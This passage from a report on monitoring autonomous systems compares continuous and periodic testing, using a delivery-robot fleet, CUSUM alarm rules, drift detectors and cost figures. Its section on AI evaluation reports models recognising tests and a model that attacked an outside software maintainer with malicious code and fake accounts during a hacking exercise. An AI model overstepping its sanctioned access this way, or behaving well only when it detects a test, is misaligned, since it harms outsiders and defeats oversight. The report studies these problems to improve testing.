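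A fixed core of scenes makes comparisons more precise. Suppose the robots failed 20 of 1,000 simulated scenes last month and 32 this month. If the two months used different random scenes, this difference would not meet the usual standard for statistical significance. If they used identical scenes, the operator can ignore scenes with the same outcome both times. If 14 scenes went from pass to fail and only two from fail to pass, chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time.

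The core becomes outdated as the city changes, and developers who know its scenes may tune the software to them. A **rotating part** guards against both problems. The operator might replace 50 scenes a month with new ones drawn from recent complaints and near misses. Because the new scenes may simply be harder, the operator should also run the previous software version on them. If both versions do badly, the scenes are hard, but if only the new version does, the software has got worse. Zhang and Esposito used the same kind of overlap to tell a strict reviewer from a declining agent.

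The operator should also vary the scenes to find where the robots fail. The Department of Defense includes automated outlier search and boundary testing among its methods. In a boundary test, the operator could move a dummy closer to a parked car until the robot no longer stops in time, then record that distance. If the distance changes from one check to the next, the robots' behaviour is drifting, even if they still pass every standard scene.

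A random sample of real work shows how often the systems fail in practice. The OpenAI study compared replayed random conversations with difficult prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. When the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the random conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Overall, though, the random conversations did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many rates hardly changed.

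Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. They can't say how much of this variation came from users, because OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during the same period. The variation is another reason to sample real work between releases as well.

Recent samples are better, though old ones still have some value. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ones. The sample should also leave out as little as possible. OpenAI excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, among others, so its results best describe the traffic that remained. If the robots' recordings fail to upload after a collision, a random sample of the uploaded ones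 will make the fleet look safer than it is.

Sparrow and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an autonomous system can face too many combinations of inputs, memory and surroundings for any sample to cover, and that nobody knows how likely each combination is. Their objection applies mainly to claims about situations the system has yet to meet. A random sample of last week's deliveries is still a sound way to estimate last week's failure rate, but it is little help in predicting the failure rate for the first week in a new city.

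**Extra weight on dangerous conditions** puts the reviewers' time where failures do most harm. Suppose 350 of the week's 7,000 deliveries, or 5%, include a road crossing at dusk. A random draw of 400 recordings would contain only about 20 of them. If the operator instead takes 200 dusk recordings and 200 others, and finds 12 failures at dusk and two among the others, 3.5% of the sample has failed. This overstates the fleet's failure rate, because the sample contains far too many dusk deliveries. The operator corrects it by weighting each group by its share of real work:

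0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.25%

This design reduces the standard error of the dusk estimate from 5.3 percentage points under the random draw to 1.7. The fleet-wide estimate becomes slightly less precise, because only half of the recordings come from the other 95% of deliveries.

The weights have to be current. If dusk crossings rise to 15% of deliveries in November, the corrected rate rises to 1.75% even if the robots behave as before in both conditions. The operator should therefore report the two rates separately as well as the total. A staged scene that never occurs in ordinary work has no known share of deliveries, so the operator can't include it in the calculation and can only record whether the robots passed it.

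When a robot fails, the operator also needs to know what went wrong. Sparrow and colleagues divide an autonomous system's decision into perception, reasoning and action selection, and recommend instruments that record each stage. A robot that hits the dummy may have failed to detect it, predicted its movement wrongly or chosen a bad response. If most failures were in perception last month and most are in prediction this month, something has changed even if the total is the same.

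### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Even a large, well-chosen sample is of little use if a system behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, puts the number of cars at nearly half a million.

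Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test from its routine. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's violation notice, which lists steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure as the software's inputs. In a laboratory, the car runs on rollers with the steering wheel still and follows a published sequence of speeds, a pattern that few real journeys match.

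Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. In 2013, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, they fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had met the standard in the laboratory. The BMW generally met the standard on the road too, so the instruments or routes probably hadn't caused the high readings. Regulators then ran their own tests, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software.

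The affected cars ran from model year 2009 to 2015, so years of laboratory tests failed to reveal the problem. Even running the same test continuously would not have helped, because the exhaust would have been clean every time. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported that, after the scandal, the agency told manufacturers it would add tests designed to find such software and would no longer rely on laboratory tests alone.

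### AI models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test detector deliberately, but language models can recognise tests without anyone programming them to. Williams and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

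A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility while working. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on a well-known set of programming tasks showed no sign that it suspected a test of its conduct, although it classified all of the tasks as tests when asked. Such suspicion appeared in 26.8% of its reasoning records from tests designed to tempt models into deceiving their overseers, and in 0.018% of those from real conversations.

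This kind of awareness was rare until recently. Hobbhahn recalls in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model, mentioned it spontaneously in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. Later figures are much higher, but they don't rise steadily. Forkast reported that the testing organisation Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. A lower figure may mean the model recognises fewer tests, or only that it writes less about them.

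Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests, uses a measure based on signals inside the model rather than on what it writes. An investigator examines these signals, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 43% of the audit records reached the threshold, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, the card gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior.

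A security incident in July 2026 shows why the missing estimate matters. The AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. The model submitted malicious code to a software project outside the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

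*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such behaviour is by running eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of their conduct much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether the newer models are better behaved or only better at recognising the test.

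Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that the responses it was receiving were fabricated. It might have behaved differently if it had believed they were real. In the original incident, by contrast, Mythos 5 stated that the real people it was attacking were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says the situation is simulated.

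They also replayed the incident in simulation, adding up to 16 statements to Mythos 5's notes to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked, the model increasingly answered that an attack would do real harm, yet it continued the attack in every run. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. A software agent may therefore act wrongly even if it gives the right answers when an operator asks what it would do, so a check has to give the agent a task and observe its actions.

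OpenAI accepts that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The typical size of the effect in ordinary work is still unknown. The robots' operator could estimate it for its own customer-service model by sending the same requests in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like a customer's message. If the error rates were 1% and 2%, the operator would need about 2,300 requests in each form to detect the difference.

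### Making checks resemble ordinary work

The simplest remedy is to score recordings of ordinary missions. During last Tuesday's deliveries, the robots could not have detected that a reviewer would later choose the recording. But those recordings cover only the conditions that happened to occur that day. To check rare conditions, the operator still has to stage missions, and these should look like normal business. For example, testers can place orders through the public app from varied addresses instead of sending three robots to an empty course.

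The operator can measure how well it has disguised a check by asking a person or a model to tell checks from real missions. Williams and colleagues did this for programming agents, whose work depends on responses from many tools. When another model simulated those responses, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original records, a copy of the code from the same date, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

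An autonomous system can recognize a test from small clues. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed test environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Making a test more realistic can also make it dangerous. Mythos 5 was able to attack outsiders because the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does as standard. Testers should therefore use recorded or simulated responses to make tests realistic, and keep the agent away from live systems. Similarly, the robots' operator can't send a child into the road to make a street test convincing.

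### Why a predictable schedule is weak

People can recognise a check too, if they know its date. Suppose a contractor cleans and adjusts the robots' lenses every week, and the operator inspects the lenses on the first Monday of each month. The contractor may work carefully just before each inspection and do little the rest of the month. The inspection would then measure unusually clean lenses, even if the contractor didn't intend to deceive anyone.

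Game theorists have studied such situations since the 1960s, when they began to model inspections under arms control treaties. In an inspection game, one side chooses when to inspect and the other decides whether to comply. Suppose the contractor saves $3,000 for each week in which it skips the work and loses $27,000 if the operator catches it. If the operator inspects with probability p in any week, skipping pays when

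(1 − p) × $3,000 > p × $27,000

which is true whenever p is below 10%. A secret inspection with a slightly higher chance than this each week makes honest work the contractor's best choice. If the operator instead inspects every tenth week on a known date, it does almost the same number of inspections, but the contractor can skip nine weeks out of ten without risk. If an inspection notices neglected lenses only half the time, p has to be above 20%.

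The operator should announce the probability of an inspection, because knowing the risk deters the contractor from skipping. Only the dates have to stay secret. The operator also has to keep inspecting after a long run of good results, since skipping becomes profitable again as soon as the contractor believes inspections have stopped.

The operator can draw lots every morning to decide whether to inspect that day, with the same small chance each day, so that the date of the last inspection can't be used to predict the next. Picking one random day in each month isn't enough, because a contractor inspected on the third knows there won't be another inspection until the next month.

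Random timing raises costs when nobody is cheating, because faults go longer before a check. The average time from a fault to the next check is half an interval if checks are evenly spaced, but a whole interval if they are fully random at the same average rate, because some gaps are long and a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap. Using the earlier figures for the robots, the best average interval shortens from 4.5 weeks to 3.2, and the lowest weekly cost rises from $8,944 to about $12,600. The operator can avoid most of this increase by keeping the expensive check on a regular schedule and adding cheap unannounced inspections of whatever people might neglect.

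When checking software, the operator has to disguise the test itself, because keeping the date secret is useful mainly against people. Volkswagen's software responded to the way the car was moving, so a surprise visit with the usual laboratory test would have found nothing. A language model likewise recognises a test by its content. Even without any wish to pass, it could come to behave well mainly in recognisable tests if its training rewarded good behaviour in them.

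Many fielded systems, however, can't do any of this. A small program that cuts a robot's motor when anything comes within half a metre, for example, doesn't learn, keeps no record of past checks, and takes only a distance as input. It can't tell a test from a real obstacle and has no goal that passing would serve. For such a program, an announced check on a regular schedule is as informative as a surprise one, and cheaper. Sparrow and colleagues likewise see no new testing problem in systems that make simple decisions from a few sensor readings, such as anti-lock brakes.

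The reply holds only if the program is simple as well as frozen. Volkswagen's software didn't learn either, but it could recognise a test because it had enough inputs and its maker had a reason to use them. Before relying on announced checks, the operator should have an engineer read the code to see which inputs affect the output, and confirm that the robots run the version the engineer read. If the supplier won't show the code, the operator can't rule out a test detector and should base its checks on real deliveries. Even with a simple program, somebody may wipe the distance sensor before an announced check, so the operator should inspect the sensor without warning.

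## Running continuous testing and counting its costs

Surprise inspections and disguised test tasks are hard to prepare for, but they leave the robots unexamined between checks. To close those gaps, the operator needs equipment and staff to review each day's deliveries and decide whether to act.

### The working parts

Continuous testing starts with logging. For each delivery, the robot stores its camera images, distance readings, choices and software version, along with what happened at the door. Most of this data describes the robot's inputs and behaviour, not how well it performed.

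Automatic test tasks measure performance directly, because the operator knows the right answers. Every hour, a scheduler might send the live customer-service model a question about the location of a test parcel, or an order for delivery to an address the company controls. The results apply only to the kinds of task in the set, and only if the tasks run on exactly the version that customers use. Anthropic had trouble reproducing the forgetfulness bug of March 2026 partly because a separate change to the display suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested external builds. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, so a test set that starts every task in a new session would never have triggered it.

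The operator can also run the next software version in shadow mode, where it receives the live camera images and calculates what it would do while the current version drives. This measures how often the two versions disagree, but someone still has to decide which was right. The recording also shows only what happened after the current version's choice. If the current version drove on where the new version would have waited at the kerb, nobody knows what the approaching cyclist would have done had the vehicle waited.

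Scoring sorts the records into passes and failures, so it is the step that measures performance in ordinary work. Either people or a model can do the scoring. An alarm rule then signals when failures have become too frequent to be explained by chance.

Finally, each shift needs a named person with the authority to act on an alarm. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found that detection and alerting are largely automated, while people still do most of the investigating. Locating the cause of a problem was the most frequently reported difficulty, appearing in 31 of their 94 sources. The automatic responses they found were mainly blocking forbidden outputs and retraining the model, neither of which would repair physical damage such as a scratched lens.

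### An alarm rule in full

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum, or **CUSUM**, in 1954. Suppose the robots normally fail on 1% of missions and the operator wants to know if the rate rises to 3%. It keeps a running score that starts at zero and changes after every scored mission:

- After a failure, add ln(0.03/0.01) = ln 3, or about 1.0986.
- After a success, subtract ln(0.99/0.97), or about 0.0204.
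- If the score would fall below zero, set it to zero.

The alarm sounds when the score reaches 9.2.

Each step is the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability at a 3% failure rate to its probability at 1%. A failure is three times as likely at 3%, so it raises the score. A success is slightly less likely, so it lowers the score, but it takes about 54 successes to cancel one failure. At the normal rate of 1%, failures come 100 missions apart on average, and the score usually returns to zero between them. At 3%, they come about 33 missions apart on average, which is usually too few to cancel each failure, so the score climbs.

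The floor at zero keeps a good record from hiding a new fault. Without it, a thousand normal missions would lower the score by about 9 on average, and evidence of a new fault would first have to offset that drop.

The threshold of 9.2 comes from a guarantee in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015). With a threshold of h, the average number of observations between false alarms is at least e^h, and e^9.2 is about 10,000. The average time to detect a real change follows from the average step. At a failure rate of 3%, the score rises by

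0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132

per mission, so it takes roughly 9.2/0.0132, or 700 missions, to reach the threshold. If the operator scores 100 missions a day, that is a week. The fleet makes 7,000 deliveries in that time, and about 140 more of them fail than usual. The testing has no gaps, and the alarm still comes a week late.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes the same calculation in terms of evidence. Each observation after the change supplies some evidence on average, and the detector has to accumulate enough to keep false alarms rare. When a language model begins to invent facts mid-answer, which is the case the paper studies, each word fragment supplies about 3.5 units of evidence, so a detector could in theory react within a few fragments. A robot's delivery supplies only 0.0132 units, so updating the score every second instead of every night would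 hardly help.

A cleverer rule would not help much either. As *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) summarises, Lorden showed that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case detection delay as false alarms become very rare. Later work extended his result to any limit on false alarms. The result assumes that the operator knows the failure rates before and after the change, but in practice the operator has to guess them.

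A wrong guess matters most when the change is small. The table shows roughly how long the same rule takes if the failure rate rises to a level other than 3%.

| New failure rate | Missions until the alarm | Time at 100 scored missions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 18,000 | Six months |
| 2% | 2,500 | 25 days |
| 3% | 700 | One week |
| 10% | 100 | One day |
| 100% | 9 | About two hours |

When the failure rate is below about 1.8%, the score tends to fall because successes lower it more overall than failures raise it. Only an unlucky run of failures then sets off the alarm. An operator that wants to detect such small changes needs a second chart tuned to them.

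The guarantee of 10,000 missions is also very cautious for rare failures. A closer calculation gives an average of about 1.5 million missions between false alarms. If the operator can accept one false alarm in 10,000 missions, a threshold of about 4.2 is enough, and the average delay falls to about 270 missions, or less than three days. The operator can find the right threshold for its own failure rates by simulating the chart, which takes almost no computing time.

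If the rise to 3% lasts, a weekly spot check is as good as continuous testing with the same number of reviews. Suppose the operator instead scores 700 of one day's deliveries every Monday and raises an alarm at 18 failures. By the earlier formula for imperfect checks, it would discover the rise after about five and a half days on average, with about as few false alarms as the chart with the threshold of 9.2.

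Hospitals use the same kind of chart to detect a rise in failed treatments. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a risk-adjusted version that gives each patient an individual expected failure rate. The robots' operator could likewise give dusk crossings their own expected failure rate. If 6% of them normally fail, a failure at dusk would add 1.00 to the score and a success would subtract 0.12. More dusk crossings in a darker month would then not set off the alarm unless the robots had also got worse.

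### False alarms under repeated testing

Many operators use a simpler rule. Every day they compare new data with old data and raise an alarm if a difference this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. That is a reasonable standard for a single test, but with nothing wrong, the probability of at least one alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

The operator should expect one or two false alarms a month from each quantity it tests this way. If it tests 14 independent quantities, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 51%.

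A limit on false alarms therefore has to refer to a period. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists three common choices: a minimum average time between false alarms, a maximum probability of a false alarm within a set period, and a maximum probability over the whole life of the monitoring. The first suits an operator planning staff workload. The last is better if the alarm automatically takes the fleet off the streets. To keep the probability of a false alarm at 5% over 30 days, the operator has to set the false-alarm probability of each daily test at about 0.17% instead of 5%, and the test will then miss more real changes.

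An average gap of 10,000 missions between false alarms is 100 days if the operator scores 100 missions a day, but ten days if it scores all 1,000 of the day's missions. If the operator keeps a separate chart for each of twenty kinds of failure, each with that same average gap, the charts would together produce a false alarm about every 500 missions.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five common drift detectors over simulated 30-day cycles, using about 30,000 records from a standard income dataset. Each record had 14 features, such as age. Every simulated day, each detector compared a batch of 50 to 500 records with a fixed reference set. In one experiment nothing changed, so every alarm was false. In the other, ages rose gradually over ten days by a total of 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. Singh ran each setting five times with different random draws.

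The Population Stability Index (PSI) compares the share of records in each of ten bands. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two distributions. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compare whole records at once. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The detection times below are for batches of 200.

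| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 200 | Days to first alarm, 10-year shift | Days to first alarm, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | No alarm | 6.4 |

PSI was useless with small batches because it raised an alarm every day, whether or not anything had changed. With 300 or more records a day, it raised no false alarms, so the robots' operator could use it on the whole fleet's 1,000 daily deliveries but not on each robot's 20. MMD, at least with its default settings, almost never raised an alarm, whether nothing had changed or the average age had risen by 20 years.

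The low figures for KS, LSDD and MMD need some caution. A daily test with a true 5% false-alarm rate would produce an average of 1.5 false-alarm days in 30, but these tests produced between 0 and 0.6. Either the tests were stricter in practice than their stated limit, or the simulated days resembled the reference data more closely than real traffic would. Singh also reports that a standard correction for multiple tests greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show identical counts with and without it, so the study is poor evidence about the correction. It is still good evidence that PSI needs large batches.

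All five detectors examined only inputs, so even a correct alarm might point to a harmless change.

Updating the reference data regularly, so that the detector compares this week with last month instead of last year, may reduce false alarms. However, *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* warns that once the reference and current windows both contain only data from after the change, the difference between them is zero. A detector that keeps no older evidence may then miss the change permanently.

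An experiment with robots produced a similar failure. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a monitor that predicts, while a robot is working, whether the task will fail, and that keeps adjusting its alarm threshold in use. When the monitor adjusted the threshold only after successful simulated runs, it flagged 94% of the failing runs and gave false alarms on 8.2% of the successful ones. When it adjusted after every run, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29% of the failing runs, because including them had shifted the threshold to treat failures as normal.

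Even the better version would be hard to use on the street because it raised false alarms in about 8% of successful runs. At that rate, a fleet making 1,000 deliveries a day would have about 80 false alarms daily. When several changes happened together, the false-alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%. Such a monitor could briefly slow the robot down, but the operator couldn't send a person to investigate every alarm.

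### When the right answer arrives late or never

CUSUM uses the outcome of each mission, but often nobody knows right away whether a mission failed. A customer may take two days to report a parcel left at the wrong door, or may assume that it never came. The hospital charts have the same problem. If a failure means a bad outcome within 30 days of treatment, a patient who is well on day ten doesn't count as a success until day 30. This delays every alarm by up to a month beyond the time calculated for the chart.

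*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, found that engineers commonly use drift in inputs and outputs as a stand-in for performance, because the correct answers are often unavailable while the system is running. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues lists this problem in 15 of its 94 sources, but only eight offer a way to deal with it.

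Partial reporting also slows detection. If customers report one wrong delivery in five, a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3% looks like a rise from 0.2% to 0.6%. A CUSUM tuned to those rates needs about 3,500 deliveries to detect the rise, instead of 700. But complaints cover the whole fleet at no extra cost, so at 1,000 deliveries a day this takes three or four days, plus the time customers take to complain. That can be faster than paying people to review 100 recordings a day. However, the share of customers who complain can change. A new "report a problem" button in the app could double the complaints overnight without any change in how the robots drive.

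When runtime assurance stops a robot half a metre from a pedestrian, nobody can observe whether the robot would have stopped by itself. The operator can replay the encounter in a simulator or have a reviewer judge it, and should count these cases separately. If the operator counts every intervention as a success because nobody was hurt, the failure rate will look steady even if the robots get worse.

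Naveed and colleagues recommend checking stand-ins against direct evidence from a sample that includes cases the monitor did not flag. The flagged cases alone show how many alarms were false, but not how many failures the monitor missed. Leest and colleagues add that failures often occur in a small part of the inputs and disappear in an overall average, so the sample should cover districts, times of day and hardware versions separately.

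### What continuous testing costs

**Human review** will probably be the largest cost for an operator that relies on people's judgement. At micro1's price of about $19 a recording, scoring 100 deliveries a day costs $13,300 a week, twice the running cost at which continuous testing broke even with perfect spot checks. micro1 paid for about 13 recordings a day. At that pace, scoring the 700 missions needed to detect a rise from 1% to 3% would take more than seven weeks.

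A model that scores the recordings is usually cheaper, but its mistakes make a real change harder to detect. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 1% of good deliveries. A real rise in failures from 1% to 3% then appears as a rise from about 1.8% to 3.4%. The operator has to reset the chart to those rates, or the model's mistakes will keep setting off the alarm. The chart then needs about 1,600 missions instead of 700 to detect the rise. If the model is cheap enough to score all 1,000 deliveries a day, the alarm still comes in under two days. People should keep scoring a small sample, because a change in the model would otherwise look like a change in the robots.

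**Computing** requirements vary widely. The robot monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* takes about 2 milliseconds per call, because it uses signals that the robot's control model already produces. Test tasks require more computing, since the live system has to carry them out. The language-model tests in *GardenBench* cost less than $50 a run, or less than $1,500 a month if an operator runs them daily.

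Marginlab runs a tracker that gives Anthropic's programming agent 50 tasks every day. Its developer estimated that the tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at pay-as-you-go prices, and used a $200-a-month subscription instead. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a single day's pass rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points before the change is statistically significant. The threshold is 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points for 1,400 tasks. Even with daily testing, it therefore takes about a week to detect a fall of five points.

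**Data links** matter more for machines that move around. Suppose each delivery produces 15 minutes of video at 2 megabits a second. The fleet's 1,000 daily deliveries then generate about 225 gigabytes. At $2 a gigabyte over the mobile network, uploading all of it costs $450 a day, and uploading a sample of 100 deliveries costs $45. The robots could upload everything overnight at the depot for much less, but then the scores would arrive up to a day late.

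**Privacy** limits what an operator may look at. During the faults of August 2025, Anthropic's own rules restricted when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. This protected users but kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to find the bugs. Delivery robots film people who never agreed to it, and scoring every delivery instead of one in a hundred exposes far more of them to a reviewer. Sending the recordings to an outside monitoring service may also break the operator's own policies, a problem Naveed and colleagues found in their sources too.

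Testing on the live fleet disrupts deliveries. Each robot makes about twenty deliveries a day, so one daily test order per robot takes up 5% of the fleet's capacity. With those 50 test missions a day, detecting a rise from 1% to 3% would take two weeks. Simulated tests avoid the lost deliveries but leave out the actual cameras and wheels.

Alarm fatigue is easy to leave out of the budget because nobody bills for it. In the earlier example, continuous testing raised two false alarms a week while harmful faults arrived about once a year, so staff would investigate roughly a hundred false alarms for each real one. If they come to dismiss half of all alarms without looking, they will probably dismiss half of the real ones too, making the detector half as sensitive in practice. Leest and colleagues report that engineers often set alarm rules by individual judgement and document them only in chat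 messages or personal notes. When those engineers leave, their colleagues can't tell which alarms they may safely ignore.

Few published figures show the total cost of continuously testing an agent in live use. One is micro1's $7,806 a month, which covers the reviewers but not the engineers who investigate and fix problems. No operator of delivery robots, driverless cars or drones appears to have published the full running cost of a continuous testing programme. Companies that sell monitoring tools publish claimed benefits instead. Sentry, for example, reports that more than 600 Anthropic engineers use its product and that incidents are resolved 20–30% faster.

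Such claims are hard to check. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report an evaluation in live production. Only one of the review's 94 sources covers models that run on devices away from a data centre, such as delivery robots. A planner for a physical fleet will have to measure that fleet's costs in a trial of a few weeks, including the hours staff spend on false alarms.

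### Faults that spot checks are likely to miss

The strongest argument for continuous testing, despite its costs, is that some faults come and go between checks. A fault at Anthropic corrupted answers from its Opus models from 25 to 28 August 2025. A monthly check would have had about a 13% chance of falling within those four days, and a weekly check a 57% chance. New tests can't reveal a fault after it ends, though the operator might still find it in old recordings if it kept them and sampled the right days.

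Continuous testing catches such faults only if it gathers evidence quickly enough. If the operator scored 100 missions a day with a threshold of 9.2, a four-day rise from 1% to 3% would usually end before the alarm sounded. Scoring all 1,000 missions would trigger the alarm on the first day. Automatically scoring every mission is therefore better for catching short faults than having people carefully review a sample.

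Faults that affect only a few users are another good reason for continuous testing. Suppose five of the fifty robots have a new type of camera, and an update raises their failure rate from 1% to 11%. A monthly test of three randomly chosen robots would include at least one of the five only 28% of the time. The failure rate of the whole fleet would rise only to 2%, and a single chart would take about 25 days to detect that at 100 scored missions a day. A separate chart for the five robots would need about 90 of their missions to detect the change. Ten of the 100 missions scored each day are theirs, so detection would take nine days, or one day if the operator scored all their missions.

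Anthropic's routing error affected some customers far more than others. About 30% of the people using its programming agent had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, while on Google's cloud platform the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. Test tasks sent through Google's platform would almost certainly have missed it, however often they ran. A testing programme therefore needs separate test tasks for each route customers use to reach the system.

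Continuous testing also accumulates evidence about rare events. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre goes from occurring in one delivery in 2,000 to one in 500. A CUSUM tuned to this change, with the same threshold of 9.2, needs about 7,200 deliveries to detect it. An automatic scorer that examines every delivery reaches that number in a week. A monthly check of 100 deliveries would take six years, by which time the software would have changed many times.

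After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. When users complained again in March 2026, the company could immediately rule out the servers that run its models as the cause, though it did not say whether these evaluations were the reason. Three changes to the software around the models had affected different groups of users on different dates, which looked from outside like a general decline. Neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first.

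One of the three was a deliberate decision. On 4 March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning the agent does before it answers. Their tests had correctly shown that results would be slightly worse and answers much faster, and they judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. It said that specific, reproducible examples from users had helped it find and fix the problems. The robots' operator should therefore keep enough staff to read complaints, even if it scores every delivery.

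## Combining continuous signals with periodic checks

Most practical plans combine methods, such as reading complaints and scoring deliveries. A continuous signal tends to reveal a fault quickly or not at all, while a periodic check is slow but can cover things the signal doesn't measure.

In the earlier cost comparison, the robots' simulator missed one in five harmful faults, such as a badly scratched lens, and waiting for complaints about those faults cost $4,000 a week. Suppose the simulator keeps running as before, and a technician can find all the faults it misses by inspecting the hardware, at $1,000 a visit. By the square-root formula, the technician should come about every two weeks. The visits and the remaining delays would together cost about $900 a week.

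Plans that combine continuous signals with periodic checks differ mainly in what triggers a thorough check. The trigger can be a known change, an alarm, a failure in a sample, or a scheduled date.

### Testing after every known change

The simplest mixture uses change triggers for everything the operator knows about and keeps the calendar for the rest:

1. List everything that can alter the robots' behaviour and put it under version control, which records each version and who changed it.
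2. Block any change that has no entry in the log.
3. Test each change before it reaches the fleet, then install it on a few robots first.
4. Restart the calendar after every full test, whatever prompted it. If the interval runs out with no such test, run one anyway.

Suppose the operator's own updates introduce three quarters of the robots' harmful faults, and a full test before each release catches all of those. The remaining faults arrive at 0.005 a week, compared with 0.02 for all harmful faults, so the best interval between calendar tests doubles from 4.5 weeks to about nine.

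The saving depends on how often the operator updates the robots. With quarterly updates and one calendar test midway between them, tests and undetected faults cost about $4,700 a week, compared with $8,944 for calendar checks alone. With monthly updates, each update triggers a test before a calendar test is due, and the cost is about $5,700. With weekly updates, the cost is more than $20,000 because every update needs a $20,000 test. If code isolation makes a $2,000 test enough for most of these updates and the operator keeps a full test every nine weeks, the cost falls to about $6,500.

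All of this depends on the log, so version control has to guarantee four things:

- **The list is complete.** It has to include maps, speed settings, the language model's instructions, the tools it can call and any memory it keeps, as well as the code. One of Anthropic's faults came from server routing and another from a single instruction about the length of answers.
- **The fleet runs what the log lists.** At start-up, each robot can calculate a hash, a short string that changes if any file changes, and compare it with the one in the log.
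- **There is no other way in.** A technician who adjusts a braking setting on the pavement must not be able to bypass the log.
- **The previous version still works.** Keeping the old files is not enough if they no longer run with the current maps and servers.

Process plants already combine these controls with periodic tests. In its guidance on safety equipment, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists both regular testing for hidden faults and management of change, which includes controlling access to software functions. It also lists periodic inspections for deterioration and "unexpected modifications", so even plants with good change control check for changes it missed.

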